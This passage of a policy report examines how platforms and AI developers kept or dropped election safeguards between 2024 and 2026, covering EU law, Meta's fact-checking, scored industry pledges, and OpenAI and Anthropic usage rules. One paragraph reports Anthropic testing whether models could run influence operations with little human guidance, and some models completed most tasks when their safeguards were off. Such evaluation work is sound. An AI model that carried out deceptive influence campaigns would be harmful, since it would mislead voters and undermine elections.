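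The effects of the new status therefore partly match what each reading predicts. The change removed commitments that LinkedIn and YouTube had barely acted on, and came just before Google withdrew a tool that people used. For the companies that stayed, the audits may show more than the old reports did. In March 2026 the signatories published their first reports since the change, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026).

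### How far the DSA has reached elections

The benchmark matters only if the Commission is willing to use it. EFCSN argues that companies that withdrew from the fact-checking commitments may be failing to reduce risks as the DSA requires, and it wants the Commission to investigate.

The largest election case so far came from Romania, which cancelled its presidential election in late 2024 after the ultranationalist Călin Georgescu won the first round. Calabrese and Müller, in *The Election Year 2024 and Tech Policy around the World*, link his success to a TikTok advertising campaign with opaque funding. The ads did not carry the political label that Romanian law requires, and TikTok did not remove them, although it bans political ads. The Commission opened an investigation under the DSA. TikTok has denied that it favoured Georgescu.

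Calabrese and Müller credit the DSA with making platforms take extra precautions before the European Parliament election of June 2024, which passed without serious trouble. They also think the law deters too little, because its enforcers are short of staff and US companies are pushing back.

The Commission has acted more firmly on other subjects. In November 2026 Meta settled a DSA case without a fine by agreeing to let EU users report illegal content in two clicks (Stanciuc, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, 2026). On 3 December the Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads, some of which used AI-generated imitations of public figures. According to the Commission, the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services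 Act*, 2026). Those assessments evidently did not make Meta deal with the problem, which is a reason to doubt that they would be enough for elections.

### Meta on two continents

Meta's fact-checking programme offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In January 2025 the same executives announced its end in the US but kept it in the EU. The US programme closed that April.

The European programme remained large. In 2025 Meta put fact-checking labels on 49.34 million items in the EU, as Mündges (2026) noted in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*. In the first half of that year, users who started to share a labelled post gave up between 53% and 66% of the time, depending on the country, compared with 46% on Facebook and 43% on Instagram a year earlier. All of these numbers come from Meta.

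In the US, users had published about 50,000 Community Notes in a year and a half. The gap is partly because each post needs its own note, even when another post making the same claim already has one. A note also doesn't reduce a post's reach, as a fact-checker's rating of "false" does.

Meta ended fact-checking in the US but not in Europe, which counts against two explanations of the US withdrawal. If Meta had only wanted to save money, or if Zuckerberg had simply stopped believing in fact-checking, the company would have had the same reason to end it in Europe. The remaining explanations are European law and American politics, but comparing the EU with the US cannot separate their effects because the two places differ in both.

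Fact-checking was still running in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries, where the DSA does not apply, when Meta announced in September 2026 that it would test Community Notes there. That was about 17 months after Meta ended fact-checking in the US. Meta can evidently keep the programme that long without a law like the DSA, so American politics explains the US decision better than the lack of such a law does. It also remains uncertain how much the DSA has helped to keep fact-checking in Europe.

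The Oversight Board (2026), a body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, noted that the announcement referred to phasing out fact-checking. It urged Meta not to treat notes as a replacement and asked for the company's criteria for expanding them. If Meta ends fact-checking in Latin America in the next few years but keeps it in the EU, the case that the law influences its decisions will be much stronger.

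Meta has kept open the option of dropping its fact-checking commitments in Europe too. It wrote in its subscription document that it will keep them under review as it introduces Community Notes. If it drops them, it will have to show that notes work, Mündges told Tech Policy Press. TikTok made its own fact-checking commitments conditional on other companies with similar services doing the same, so a withdrawal by Meta could end TikTok's commitments as well.

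### The end of political ads in the EU

A separate EU regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. Since 2019, Google had voluntarily done much of what such a law is meant to achieve by verifying EU election advertisers, showing who paid for their ads and publishing the data.

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU before the regulation applied. It objected that the definition of a political ad was too broad to apply reliably at scale, that no reliable data covered every local election in 27 countries, and that technical guidance might arrive only months before the deadline (Kroeber-Riel, 2024, *An update on political advertising in the European Union*). Google had already stopped selling political ads in France, Canada and Brazil after new rules there. Meta announced the same decision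 for the EU on 25 July 2025, according to PPC Land.

Both companies complied by leaving the market. A law meant to guarantee disclosure ended a voluntary disclosure rule that had lasted about six years in the EU. Google's similar rule in the US, where there is no comparable federal law, was still in force in September 2026. Civil society groups protested in Liberties' *Google's Political Advertising Ban in Europe Will Restrict Political Discourse Online* that Google's decision would limit what citizens could hear.

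Hungary's parliamentary election of April 2026 tested the bans. Most political ads disappeared, but weak filters let others reach large audiences, according to Political Capital (2026), a Hungarian think tank. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory reported that Political Capital found 457 political ads on Meta's platforms in January and February, 456 of them from actors affiliated with Fidesz, the ruling party. Meta labelled many of these ads as political only after they had circulated.

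One Facebook page ran 121 ads for five AI-generated videos between 20 February and 10 April. Meta identified all 121 as political and removed ads one by one, but the operators reposted the same material under a new number, usually within a day, according to Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap*. Tech Policy Press reported that a candidate in Cyprus kept advertising after 19 violations. Meta's enforcement there appeared to target individual ads rather than the advertiser, a weakness also found by the audit of Facebook's ads in 2020.

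The bans also made checking harder. Liberties pointed out that Google leaves ads that breach its ban out of its public archive, so outsiders have little to examine. Advertisers who once had to disclose who paid for a political ad now have a reason to hide that it is political.

### State laws in the United States

The US has no equivalent of the EU's benchmark, and courts might not allow one. The Supreme Court has treated a platform's choices about which posts to carry as protected expression, and a federal law known as Section 230 shields platforms from most civil liability for what their users post. Many state attempts to regulate moderation since 2018 have failed in the legislature or in court, according to Calabrese and Müller.

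States have also passed laws against deceptive AI media in election campaigns. Texas and California passed the first in 2019, and more than half the states had one by 2025. These laws typically require a label or prohibit deceptive imitations of candidates in the weeks before a vote.

California adopted two laws on deceptive election media in September 2024, and a federal judge struck both down in August 2025. AB 2839 banned distributing such media, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. Judge John Mendez ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230. Neither law was aimed at the companies that build AI models, so those companies' election pledges would have remained voluntary even if both laws had survived.

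Two newer state laws do apply to AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Like the EU, California holds a company to a document it wrote itself. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

The duty covers only catastrophic risk. California's legislature defined this as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

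A cloned voice that tells voters to stay at home would not qualify, and neither would a chatbot that gives the wrong polling date. An AI-run cyberattack on election systems might, if the damage was large enough. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also targets harm on this scale. A developer in California or New York could therefore delete its election policy without breaching either state's safety law. The EU's AI Act is more relevant to elections because it includes a duty to label deepfakes, which was due to apply from August 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*.

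## What signatories of joint AI pledges did afterwards

State safety laws don't oblige an AI developer to keep an election promise, so outsiders can judge the joint pledges mainly by what the companies later reported about themselves. The Brennan Center used these reports to score the 27 companies that signed the Munich accord of February 2024, and researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford did the same for the 16 companies that made commitments to the Biden White House from July 2023.

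### What the Munich accord required

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) lists the accord's eight commitments. In plain words, the companies said they would:

1. Develop tools that identify AI-generated media, such as watermarks and metadata.
2. Test their models for the risk that people could use them to make deceptive election content.
3. Try to detect such content on their platforms.
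4. Respond to it under their own policies, for example by labelling it.
5. Share good practice and detection tools with each other.
6. Tell the public about their policies and what they had done.
7. Consult civil society groups, academics and other experts.
8. Help the public to recognise deceptive AI content.

Several commitments introduced examples with phrases such as "this might include" or "for instance", so a company could do none of the examples and still claim to have kept its word. Others used firmer phrases, such as "by sharing best practices".

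The accord covered only elections held in 2024. The companies did not agree on metrics, so each decided what to count and report. They appointed no auditor. They promised to consult civil society groups but made none a party to the accord, so nobody outside the industry had standing to ask for evidence.

The accord's 27 signatories make it look broader than it was. Microsoft and its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub signed separately and count as three of them. Some signatories, such as the processor designer Arm, neither made nor distributed AI media.

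### Three requests for a progress report

Signatories had three chances to describe their progress. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, the accord's website published updates in September 2024, and the Brennan Center emailed all 27 in December 2024.

| Request | Companies asked | Companies that answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's letter, May 2024 | 26 | 22 | 85% |
| Accord website, September 2024 | 27 | 13 | 48% |
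| Brennan Center's email, December 2024 | 27 | 12 | 44% |

The first two counts come from the centre's score sheets for each company and match the "85 percent" and "less than half" in its report. The centre also counted Microsoft's reply to Warner as a reply from LinkedIn and GitHub, which is one reason its figure is higher than the 19 replies from 24 companies that Washington Technology reported at the time.

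Companies were almost twice as likely to answer the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee as they were to answer a policy institute. This fits the earlier finding that platforms respond to politicians who can hurt them. But the institute asked after the US election, when the companies had less reason to advertise their work, and three requests are too few to separate the two explanations.

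The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* covers February to September 2024, so it stops before the US presidential election in November. The only collective record of the weeks around the vote is the dozen replies to the centre's email.

### How the Brennan Center scored the answers

For each of the three requests, the centre rated each company on each commitment. A company "met" a commitment if it described specific actions covering most of the accord's examples. It "partially" met one if it offered some evidence but too little detail. It had "not met" one if it skipped the commitment or sent no report. The centre excused companies from commitments that did not apply to their products, such as content policies for Arm.

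In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center combined each company's best rating on each commitment into a composite score. According to the report's methods appendix, the centre assumed good faith and accepted written claims as true without checking them against outside information.

Companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments across the three requests, and 75% in their replies to Warner. Of the "not met" ratings, 65.5% went to companies that had sent no report. A low score therefore usually means that a company didn't answer, and is weak evidence of what it did.

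The answers also varied in quality. Google told Warner that it was educating the public through election information panels on several services, €25 million for media literacy programmes, and support for the Global Fact Check Fund. The centre rated this as meeting the commitment. On the accord's website, Google wrote only that it supported media literacy efforts, which the centre rated as partial.

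X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", but did not say how. Stability AI, which makes image generators, cited its membership of an industry group on content authenticity as evidence of cooperation, without saying what it had contributed.

When a company gives a specific answer, outsiders can later check whether it kept going. Google had named its programmes, and in 2025 it stopped contributing to two funds for fact-checking and media literacy, one of which had a €25 million commitment. Part of the work that earned Google the top rating in February 2025 therefore ended within the year. Outsiders could not check X's claim to be alert in the same way.

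### What the scores can't show

The ratings depend on what each company reported. Microsoft got "not met" on testing its models because it mentioned no tests for election risks in any of its three reports. Microsoft makes widely used image generators and was a founding member of an industry forum on AI safety, so it probably ran such tests but didn't report them.

The opposite error also occurred when the centre rated Amazon as having met the commitment to test its models for election risks. Schrantz (2025), replying to the centre on behalf of Amazon, described tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, along with watermarks and industry partnerships, but did not mention elections. The centre gave Meta only a partial rating on the same commitment because Meta's update mentioned extensive testing but gave no examples related to elections.

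Google's ratings for public education contain another inconsistency. The centre rated Google's update on the accord's website as partial, but rated its later email, which referred the centre back to that update, as meeting the commitment. This did not affect Google's composite score, because its reply to Warner had already earned the top rating, but it shows how much judgment the ratings involve.

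ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok answered every request, but this did not guarantee a good score. LG did not fully meet any commitment. Its entry on the accord's website described an assistant for LG's own employees that cites its sources, which has little to do with elections.

It is also hard to tell what the accord changed, because companies reported measures they had adopted before signing it. Meta's update included a rule, in force since January 2024, requiring advertisers to disclose AI-made material in political ads. Google cited its disclosure rule for election ads, which dates from November 2023. In its reply to Warner, Adobe referred to an industry coalition it had helped found in 2019.

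Some signatories did take new measures afterwards. GitHub changed its rules in April 2024 to prohibit projects designed to produce AI disinformation, and Anthropic tightened its usage policy on elections in May. Stability AI told Warner that after signing the accord it had begun to block high-risk prompts in its assistant before they could produce political disinformation. This is the clearest case of a company linking a new safeguard to the accord, but it rests on the company's own account.

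True Media, a nonprofit signatory that gave journalists and governments free tools for detecting deepfakes, closed before anyone had finished assessing its compliance. Microsoft had cited their partnership as part of its own detection work. On 7 January 2025 True Media announced that it would shut down its detector and release the technology as open source, and it ceased operations a week later.

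The scores show which commitments each company was willing to describe in public. The Munich accord made no provision for a second round, but if the centre had repeated the exercise in 2026, it could also have shown which companies had stopped describing their commitments.

### The commitments to the Biden White House

The 2023 White House commitments had no end date and covered AI safety in general rather than elections. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies that made them: seven in July 2023, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.

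The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator required, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as "advancing privacy".

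The scores are based only on what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not on leaks or press reports. A zero therefore means that no adequate evidence was found, but it does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, then Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed a year after the first group and had less than six months to publish anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The researchers suspected that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to what the White House wanted.

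Companies scored best on provenance, the only commitment that bears directly on election deepfakes, with an average of 92%. But half of the 16 companies made no audio or image models, so they met the commitment without doing anything. The other eight averaged 84%, still the best result on any commitment, although Apple scored zero. The indicators measured whether a company had a watermark or metadata system, but not whether a label survived once someone posted the image elsewhere, which matters more to voters.

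Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits its other results. Three companies met two of the three indicators and none met all three, so the remaining two companies must have met one each. That makes eight points out of a possible 48, or 17%.

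Two indicators unrelated to provenance also matter for elections. Only Google and Inflection showed that they "empower" their trust and safety teams, who write and enforce the rules. No company showed that it supported efforts to help citizens understand AI and its limits.

### Two scores for the same companies

Ten companies made both pledges. The table leaves out Adobe, whose published White House score appears to be a misprint, since it is out of order in the paper's ranking and doesn't fit the paper's averages.

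| Company | Munich reports sent (of 3) | Munich commitments met / partially met / not met | White House score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 8 / 0 / 0 | 83% |
| Google | 3 | 8 / 0 / 0 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 3 | 6 / 1 / 1 | 73% |
| Meta | 2 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 67% |
| Amazon | 2 | 5 / 1 / 2 | 67% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 4 / 3 / 1 | 80% |
| IBM | 1 | 2 / 4 / 2 | 53% |
| Inflection | 1 | 1 / 6 / 1 | 37% |
| Stability AI | 2 | 1 / 6 / 1 | 37% |

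The two rankings are similar apart from Anthropic's position. This is some evidence that the scores measure something real, though that may only be how much each company publishes. Both studies relied on companies' own accounts, and OpenAI and Google have large policy staffs to write them.

Anthropic's results depended heavily on the scorer's rules. Wang and colleagues gave it full marks on provenance because its models produced only text, which the indicators did not cover. The Brennan Center gave Anthropic a partial rating on the equivalent commitment, partly because the company had mentioned no tools for identifying where content came from. Anthropic also lost marks for not mentioning public education in its reports and for not answering the centre's email.

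The two studies' findings differ even more on public education. The Brennan Center rated OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta as meeting their promise to help the public recognise deceptive AI content. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 16 companies had met the White House's broader promise to help citizens understand the technology. The two promises are somewhat different, but a company could accurately cite either result.

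Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges state what evidence would count as keeping them and be aimed at companies able to carry them out. They also recommended that companies publish a report within a set period, such as six months. The Munich accord had the faults these recommendations were meant to fix. Both studies concluded that the companies' progress was largely impossible to verify.

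President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the companies' commitments, and the US still has no federal regulations to replace them. The first seven companies' commitments were 40 months old in December 2026, but the only systematic evidence that the companies were acting on them ends at 17 months.

### After the accord expired

No one appears to have renewed the Munich accord. When Warner wrote to technology companies again in March 2026, more than a year after its term ended, he cited the 2024 accord but no successor, which he would presumably have mentioned if one existed.

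The accord's one-year term was shorter than the announced lifetime of any of the fourteen platform rules counted earlier, the shortest of which lasted 16 months. The comparison is a little unfair because only the accord had an end date, but the companies chose that date and could have extended it.

Warner (2026) sent the same text to companies as different as Adobe, Anthropic, Bluesky and Canva. He asked makers of AI and editing software to take six steps:

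- attach content credentials and visible watermarks to everything their products make;
- require companies that resell their tools to do the same;
- share their detection methods with platforms and trusted news organisations;
- set up rapid-response channels through which journalists and civil society groups can have suspect media checked;
- give victims of impersonation a way to report it;
- look for impersonation campaigns themselves and warn the victims.

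He made ten requests of social media platforms, including that they screen uploads for credentials, build or buy detectors for media without them, and keep a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules.

These requests were much more precise than the Munich accord. An outsider can check whether a file carries credentials, or search a database of removed posts. The request about resellers addressed a problem the accord had largely ignored, which is that a developer's safeguards may not apply when another company builds a product on its model.

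In 2026, unlike in 2024, Warner set no deadline and asked no questions. His office published the 2024 replies, but there seems to be no similar collection for 2026, so it is unclear which of the 17 recipients answered. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did publish their own plans for the midterms later in the year.

Companies also risked less by ignoring Warner in 2026 than in 2024, when he chaired the Intelligence Committee. Republicans had since taken control of the Senate, leaving him in the minority.

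### "Backsliding"

Lawmakers' letters became sharper as the midterms approached. In August 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, led 18 lawmakers in calling on Mark Zuckerberg to explain Meta's weakened election safeguards. The Office of Congressman Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026) warned that the changes could leave voters more exposed to deepfakes. Meta had signed the Munich accord and scored well on it, with six commitments met and two partially met. The centre had given Meta credit for its network of fact-checkers, which Meta closed in the US two months after the centre published its scores.

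On 20 October, two weeks before the vote, senior Democrats who oversee intelligence and elections accused technology companies of "backsliding" on election security. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* that they wanted both social media companies and AI developers to do more against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content. The four leading signatories (Warner, Senator Alex Padilla, and Representatives Jim Himes and Joe Morelle) urged the companies to "enhance--not reduce" their efforts in the final days, according to Padilla's press release, which Targeted News Service carried.

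The next day, Warner told reporters that he had sent a "fairly testy letter" to 25 of the largest technology companies, probably the same letter. *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises* (Belmore, 2026) reports that he accused them of failing to keep a promise to take down or clearly label AI-generated election fakes. "They have hugely ..." he said.

Warner's charge is broader than the evidence for it. In the 2024 accord, the companies promised only to seek to address fakes "appropriately" during that year's elections. They never jointly promised to take down or clearly label every one. A company could reply that it had broken no promise, though that would show how little the accord required. Warner was also running for re-election when he made the charge, 13 days before the vote.

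"Backsliding" fits Meta, which had ended a programme it had cited as evidence of keeping the accord. The word fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well, since both published plans for the midterms that added to what they had offered in 2024. The letter addressed platforms and AI developers together, and the two are easy to confuse from the outside.

The October letter may matter more after the election than before it, because Democrats won both chambers in the midterms and will be able to issue subpoenas from 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that lawmakers say they will open, and one of its categories is platforms, privacy and elections.

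AI developers' behavior in 2027 will test the earlier argument that political pressure, more than public attention, determines when companies drop contested rules. If pressure can also lead companies to adopt such rules, AI developers should become more willing to make or renew election pledges in 2027, even though no federal election is near. If public attention matters more, they will do little until 2028.

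### The White House accord of September 2026

The newest joint pledge is a voluntary accord that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The companies agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place and to hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work. Each will also set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

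The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. The text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law over time. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Trump issued an executive order the same day and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the companies' terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

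The six companies signed the new accord five weeks before the midterms, but none of its reported terms concerns elections. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as an agreement on the safety of very powerful AI systems, or "super intelligence". Four of the companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had earlier made election pledges by signing the Munich accord. Nvidia and xAI did not sign that accord, but X did, and X has belonged to xAI since 2025.

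The 2026 accord is better designed than the Munich accord in one important way, because it provides for an external auditor. In 2025 the Brennan Center recommended a more independent version of this for future election accords, in which signatories would pay into a common fund and a board of academics and civil society experts would supervise the auditors. Under the 2026 accord, each company hires its own auditor, and the reports go to a committee of its own directors. Unless the companies also publish the reports, the public will learn little more than it did from the letters to Warner.

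The administration has at least followed up. On 3 December the chairs of its AI task force and the company leaders agreed on deadlines for the four central goals of the accord, which is still nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quoted the news site Semafor. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reported that they also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The signatories of the Munich accord never had such deadlines.

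The first audits will therefore begin after the midterms. An auditor would have reason to examine a company's election safeguards only if the company had listed them among its internal controls, which the accord does not require.

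## How AI developers' own election rules changed, 2024 to 2026

Nobody outside the companies audits their election safeguards yet, so the best evidence of what a developer promises is the wording of its rules and when that wording changed. OpenAI keeps a changelog at the bottom of its usage policy, and Anthropic leaves old versions of its policy online. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI offer less to compare, so the main evidence for them is Bernard's survey of June 2026, five months before the midterms.

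Rules of this kind seem to have had some effect in 2024. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) interviewed campaign professionals and concluded that company policies had helped prevent harmful uses of AI that year, but that those norms were now "crumbling". People who had misused the tools had little reason to admit it, so the interviews may overstate how well the policies worked.

The table marks each rule or service as kept, narrowed, dropped or added. "Narrowed" means the company now allows part of what it used to forbid, and "dropped" means it removed the whole rule. xAI is missing because it had no election rule to change.

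| Company | Rule or service | Latest position | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ban on political campaigning | In force Nov 2026, for "scaled" messaging | Narrowed |
| OpenAI | Tracking persuasion as a model risk | Ended Apr 2025 | Dropped |
| OpenAI | Ban on political ads | Announced May 2026 for "this cycle" | Added |
| OpenAI | Official voting data and live vote counts | In ChatGPT for the midterms | Added |
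| Anthropic | Ban on promoting candidates, parties or issues | Limited since Sept 2025 | Narrowed |
| Anthropic | Ban on targeting voters | Ended 12 Nov 2026 | Dropped |
| Anthropic | Ban on lobbying | Gone by Nov 2026 | Dropped |
| Anthropic | Link to TurboVote | Renewed, with voting data added | Kept |
| Google | Gemini's refusal of election questions | Ended by June 2026 | Dropped |
| Microsoft | Election plan of Nov 2023 | No update found by June 2026 | Unclear |
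| Meta | Ban on AI ad tools for political advertisers | No confirmation for 2026 | Unclear |
| Perplexity | Election hub | Inactive in June 2026 | Dropped |
| ElevenLabs | Election rules | In place in June 2026 | Kept |

Narrowing a rule is a refinement if it allows harmless uses that the old rule banned, but it is erosion if it allows the harm the rule was written to prevent. Companies describe nearly every change as a refinement, so the better test is whether the company still forbids the harm it first gave as its reason for the rule.

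### OpenAI

In its January 2024 plan for that year's elections, OpenAI barred people from building applications for political campaigning or lobbying. It said it was still working out how effective its tools might be at personalised persuasion, and that the ban would stand until it knew more.

OpenAI's ban on political campaigning outlasted two national elections. A November 2025 copy of its *Usage policies* (2025) prohibits "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities" (demobilization means discouraging people from voting). *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026, has the same wording. The ban was then 34 months old, counting from the January 2024 policy revision.

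OpenAI has changed what it counts as political campaigning. By June 2026, its help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defined the term as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT for internal memos, budgets, research summaries and compliance work, and people may use it to draft speeches that a person will deliver. Nobody may use it to write campaign messages in bulk, run a public campaign chatbot or decide which voter should receive which message. OpenAI also prohibits messages tailored to individuals or groups, even if a person reviews each one before it is sent.

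Judged by the reason OpenAI gave in 2024, it has refined its rule. It was worried about personalised persuasion, which it still forbids in some detail. The uses it now allows are mostly office work, which was never the concern. The company says it is keeping the remaining limits to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt, so it still presents the ban as provisional.

OpenAI does not say how many messages make a campaign "scaled", and it lists campaign emails among its examples of prohibited content without saying whether a volunteer may ask for help with a single email. Reviewers would probably disagree about such a request, as the researchers who audited Facebook's political ads disagreed about 23% of their sample. Bernard pointed out that the published rules are also inconsistent, since the usage policy bans any political campaigning while the election plan bans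 only the scaled kind.

The November 2026 policy also allows OpenAI to grant chosen partners exceptions to "certain restrictions", case by case, a change that could matter more than the definition. The example it gives is national security work, and nothing suggests that a political campaign has received an exception. But the policy does not rule out exceptions for campaigning, and it does not commit OpenAI to publishing the ones it grants.

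In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company measures before it releases a model. The first version, from December 2023, had included it. OpenAI said it would handle the risk by other means, including its ban on campaigning and lobbying and its investigations of misuse. That approach has some merit, because a persuasive model does harm mainly when somebody uses it to manipulate people, and a usage rule addresses that directly. But the change still eroded OpenAI's safeguards, more by reducing measurement than by loosening prohibitions. Outsiders lost the persuasion ratings that OpenAI used to publish with new models, and with them a way to judge whether the company has learned what it said in 2024 it needed to know.

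The ban on political advertising is newer, because OpenAI only began to show ads in some of its consumer products in 2026. In its May plan, OpenAI tied the ban to "this cycle". In its October update, it wrote that it continues to prohibit political ads and gave no time limit, but it left the May sentence on the same page.

For the midterms, OpenAI mostly added information, mainly voting data from Democracy Works, which it offered in several languages, and vote counts from the Associated Press, which also covered Brazil. There was demand for this. Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* cited a Rainey Center poll in which about one in five voters had used AI, or might use it, for political information or voting decisions. OpenAI also gave state election authorities and voting machine makers free access to models for cyber defence.

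Some of OpenAI's May plan repeated what the company had already announced, such as the SynthID watermark the week before, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms*. David Becker, who runs the Center for Election Innovation & Research, welcomed the plan anyway and hoped other companies would follow.

OpenAI also endorsed two Senate bills. One would ban knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made media about federal candidates, and the other would have a federal commission write voluntary guidelines for election offices. Bernard observed that neither seems to put any burden on the companies whose models produce the media. OpenAI's own promises would remain voluntary if both passed.

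### Anthropic

Anthropic began with a ban at least as wide as OpenAI's and has since cut it back much further than OpenAI has. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June 2024, forbade customers to use Claude to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", solicit votes or donations, or lobby officials about legislation. The ban itself was older. A note of 28 May 2024 added to Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) described the new wording as a clearer definition of activities the company already prohibited.

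Read literally, this covered even a parent who asked Claude to improve a leaflet in favour of a new school crossing, since the parent was advocating for an issue. Anthropic probably did not pursue such people. *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), which Anthropic published four weeks before the 2024 vote, described automated enforcement with human audits, reviews of how business customers were using its models, and suspension of accounts in "some extreme cases". It did not give the number of accounts suspended.

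Anthropic abandoned the blanket ban in 2025. It wrote in its *Usage policy update* that users had complained that the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. The new policy prohibited only uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involved "voter and campaign targeting". Plushcap's *Usage policy update* gives the effective date as 15 September 2025, so the 2024 wording lasted 15 months.

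Anthropic's change was mostly a refinement. The reason it gave matches what it changed, and its rules still prohibit deception, interference and targeting. But the change did loosen the rules by letting campaigns use Claude to write partisan material in quantity, which OpenAI still forbids. It came a little over ten months after a presidential election, about when platforms tended to withdraw their rules, though Anthropic announced it, unlike Twitter in 2021.

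Anthropic also applied the new rule in its tests. In the 600-prompt test behind its April 2026 plan, it counted "creating campaign content" among the legitimate requests. A model that refused to write a candidate's leaflet would have complied with the 2024 policy but would lose a point in the 2026 test. The scores of 99.8% and 100% do not show whether Claude has become stricter or laxer since 2024, because Anthropic changed which answers count as correct.

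Anthropic also tested for the first time whether a model could plan and carry out an influence operation without human prompting along the way. Its latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were on. Without safeguards, only Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half, and Anthropic judged that even these would need substantial human direction.

The next revision came on 8 October 2026, 26 days before the midterms. Anthropic reported in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. The company had already banned this in rules spread across several sections, which it now combined into one section on deceptive campaigns. That section also prohibits planting misleading material in the sources that search engines and chatbots use for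 their answers.

The same revision removed the ban on targeting. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in a copy from late November, has a section on democratic processes that covers automated calls to voters that hide their artificial origin, imitations of candidates and election authorities, false information about voting, interference with counting, and deception or intimidation to keep people from voting. It does not mention targeting. The rules for all users also no longer mention lobbying, although they still forbid hiding who pays for a message to officials.

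Two reporters gave opposite accounts of Anthropic's revised election policy, each accurate about a different part of it. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, wrote for Engadget that Anthropic was tightening the policy before the midterms. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, told advertisers that campaigns no longer faced a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. But the new policy took effect on 12 November, nine days after the vote, so the midterms were held under the old one, which banned such targeting and lacked the new section on deception.

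Anthropic dropped its ban on voter targeting, which is harder to call a refinement. In 2025 the company prohibited the practice as "misleading or invasive". Its privacy rules still forbid misusing private information and building profiles of people for sale or disclosure without their agreement. However, the rule on profiles applies only when the profile serves another prohibited use, and targeting voters is no longer one. A campaign with a lawfully obtained voter file could apparently use Claude to choose the argument most likely to persuade each voter in it.

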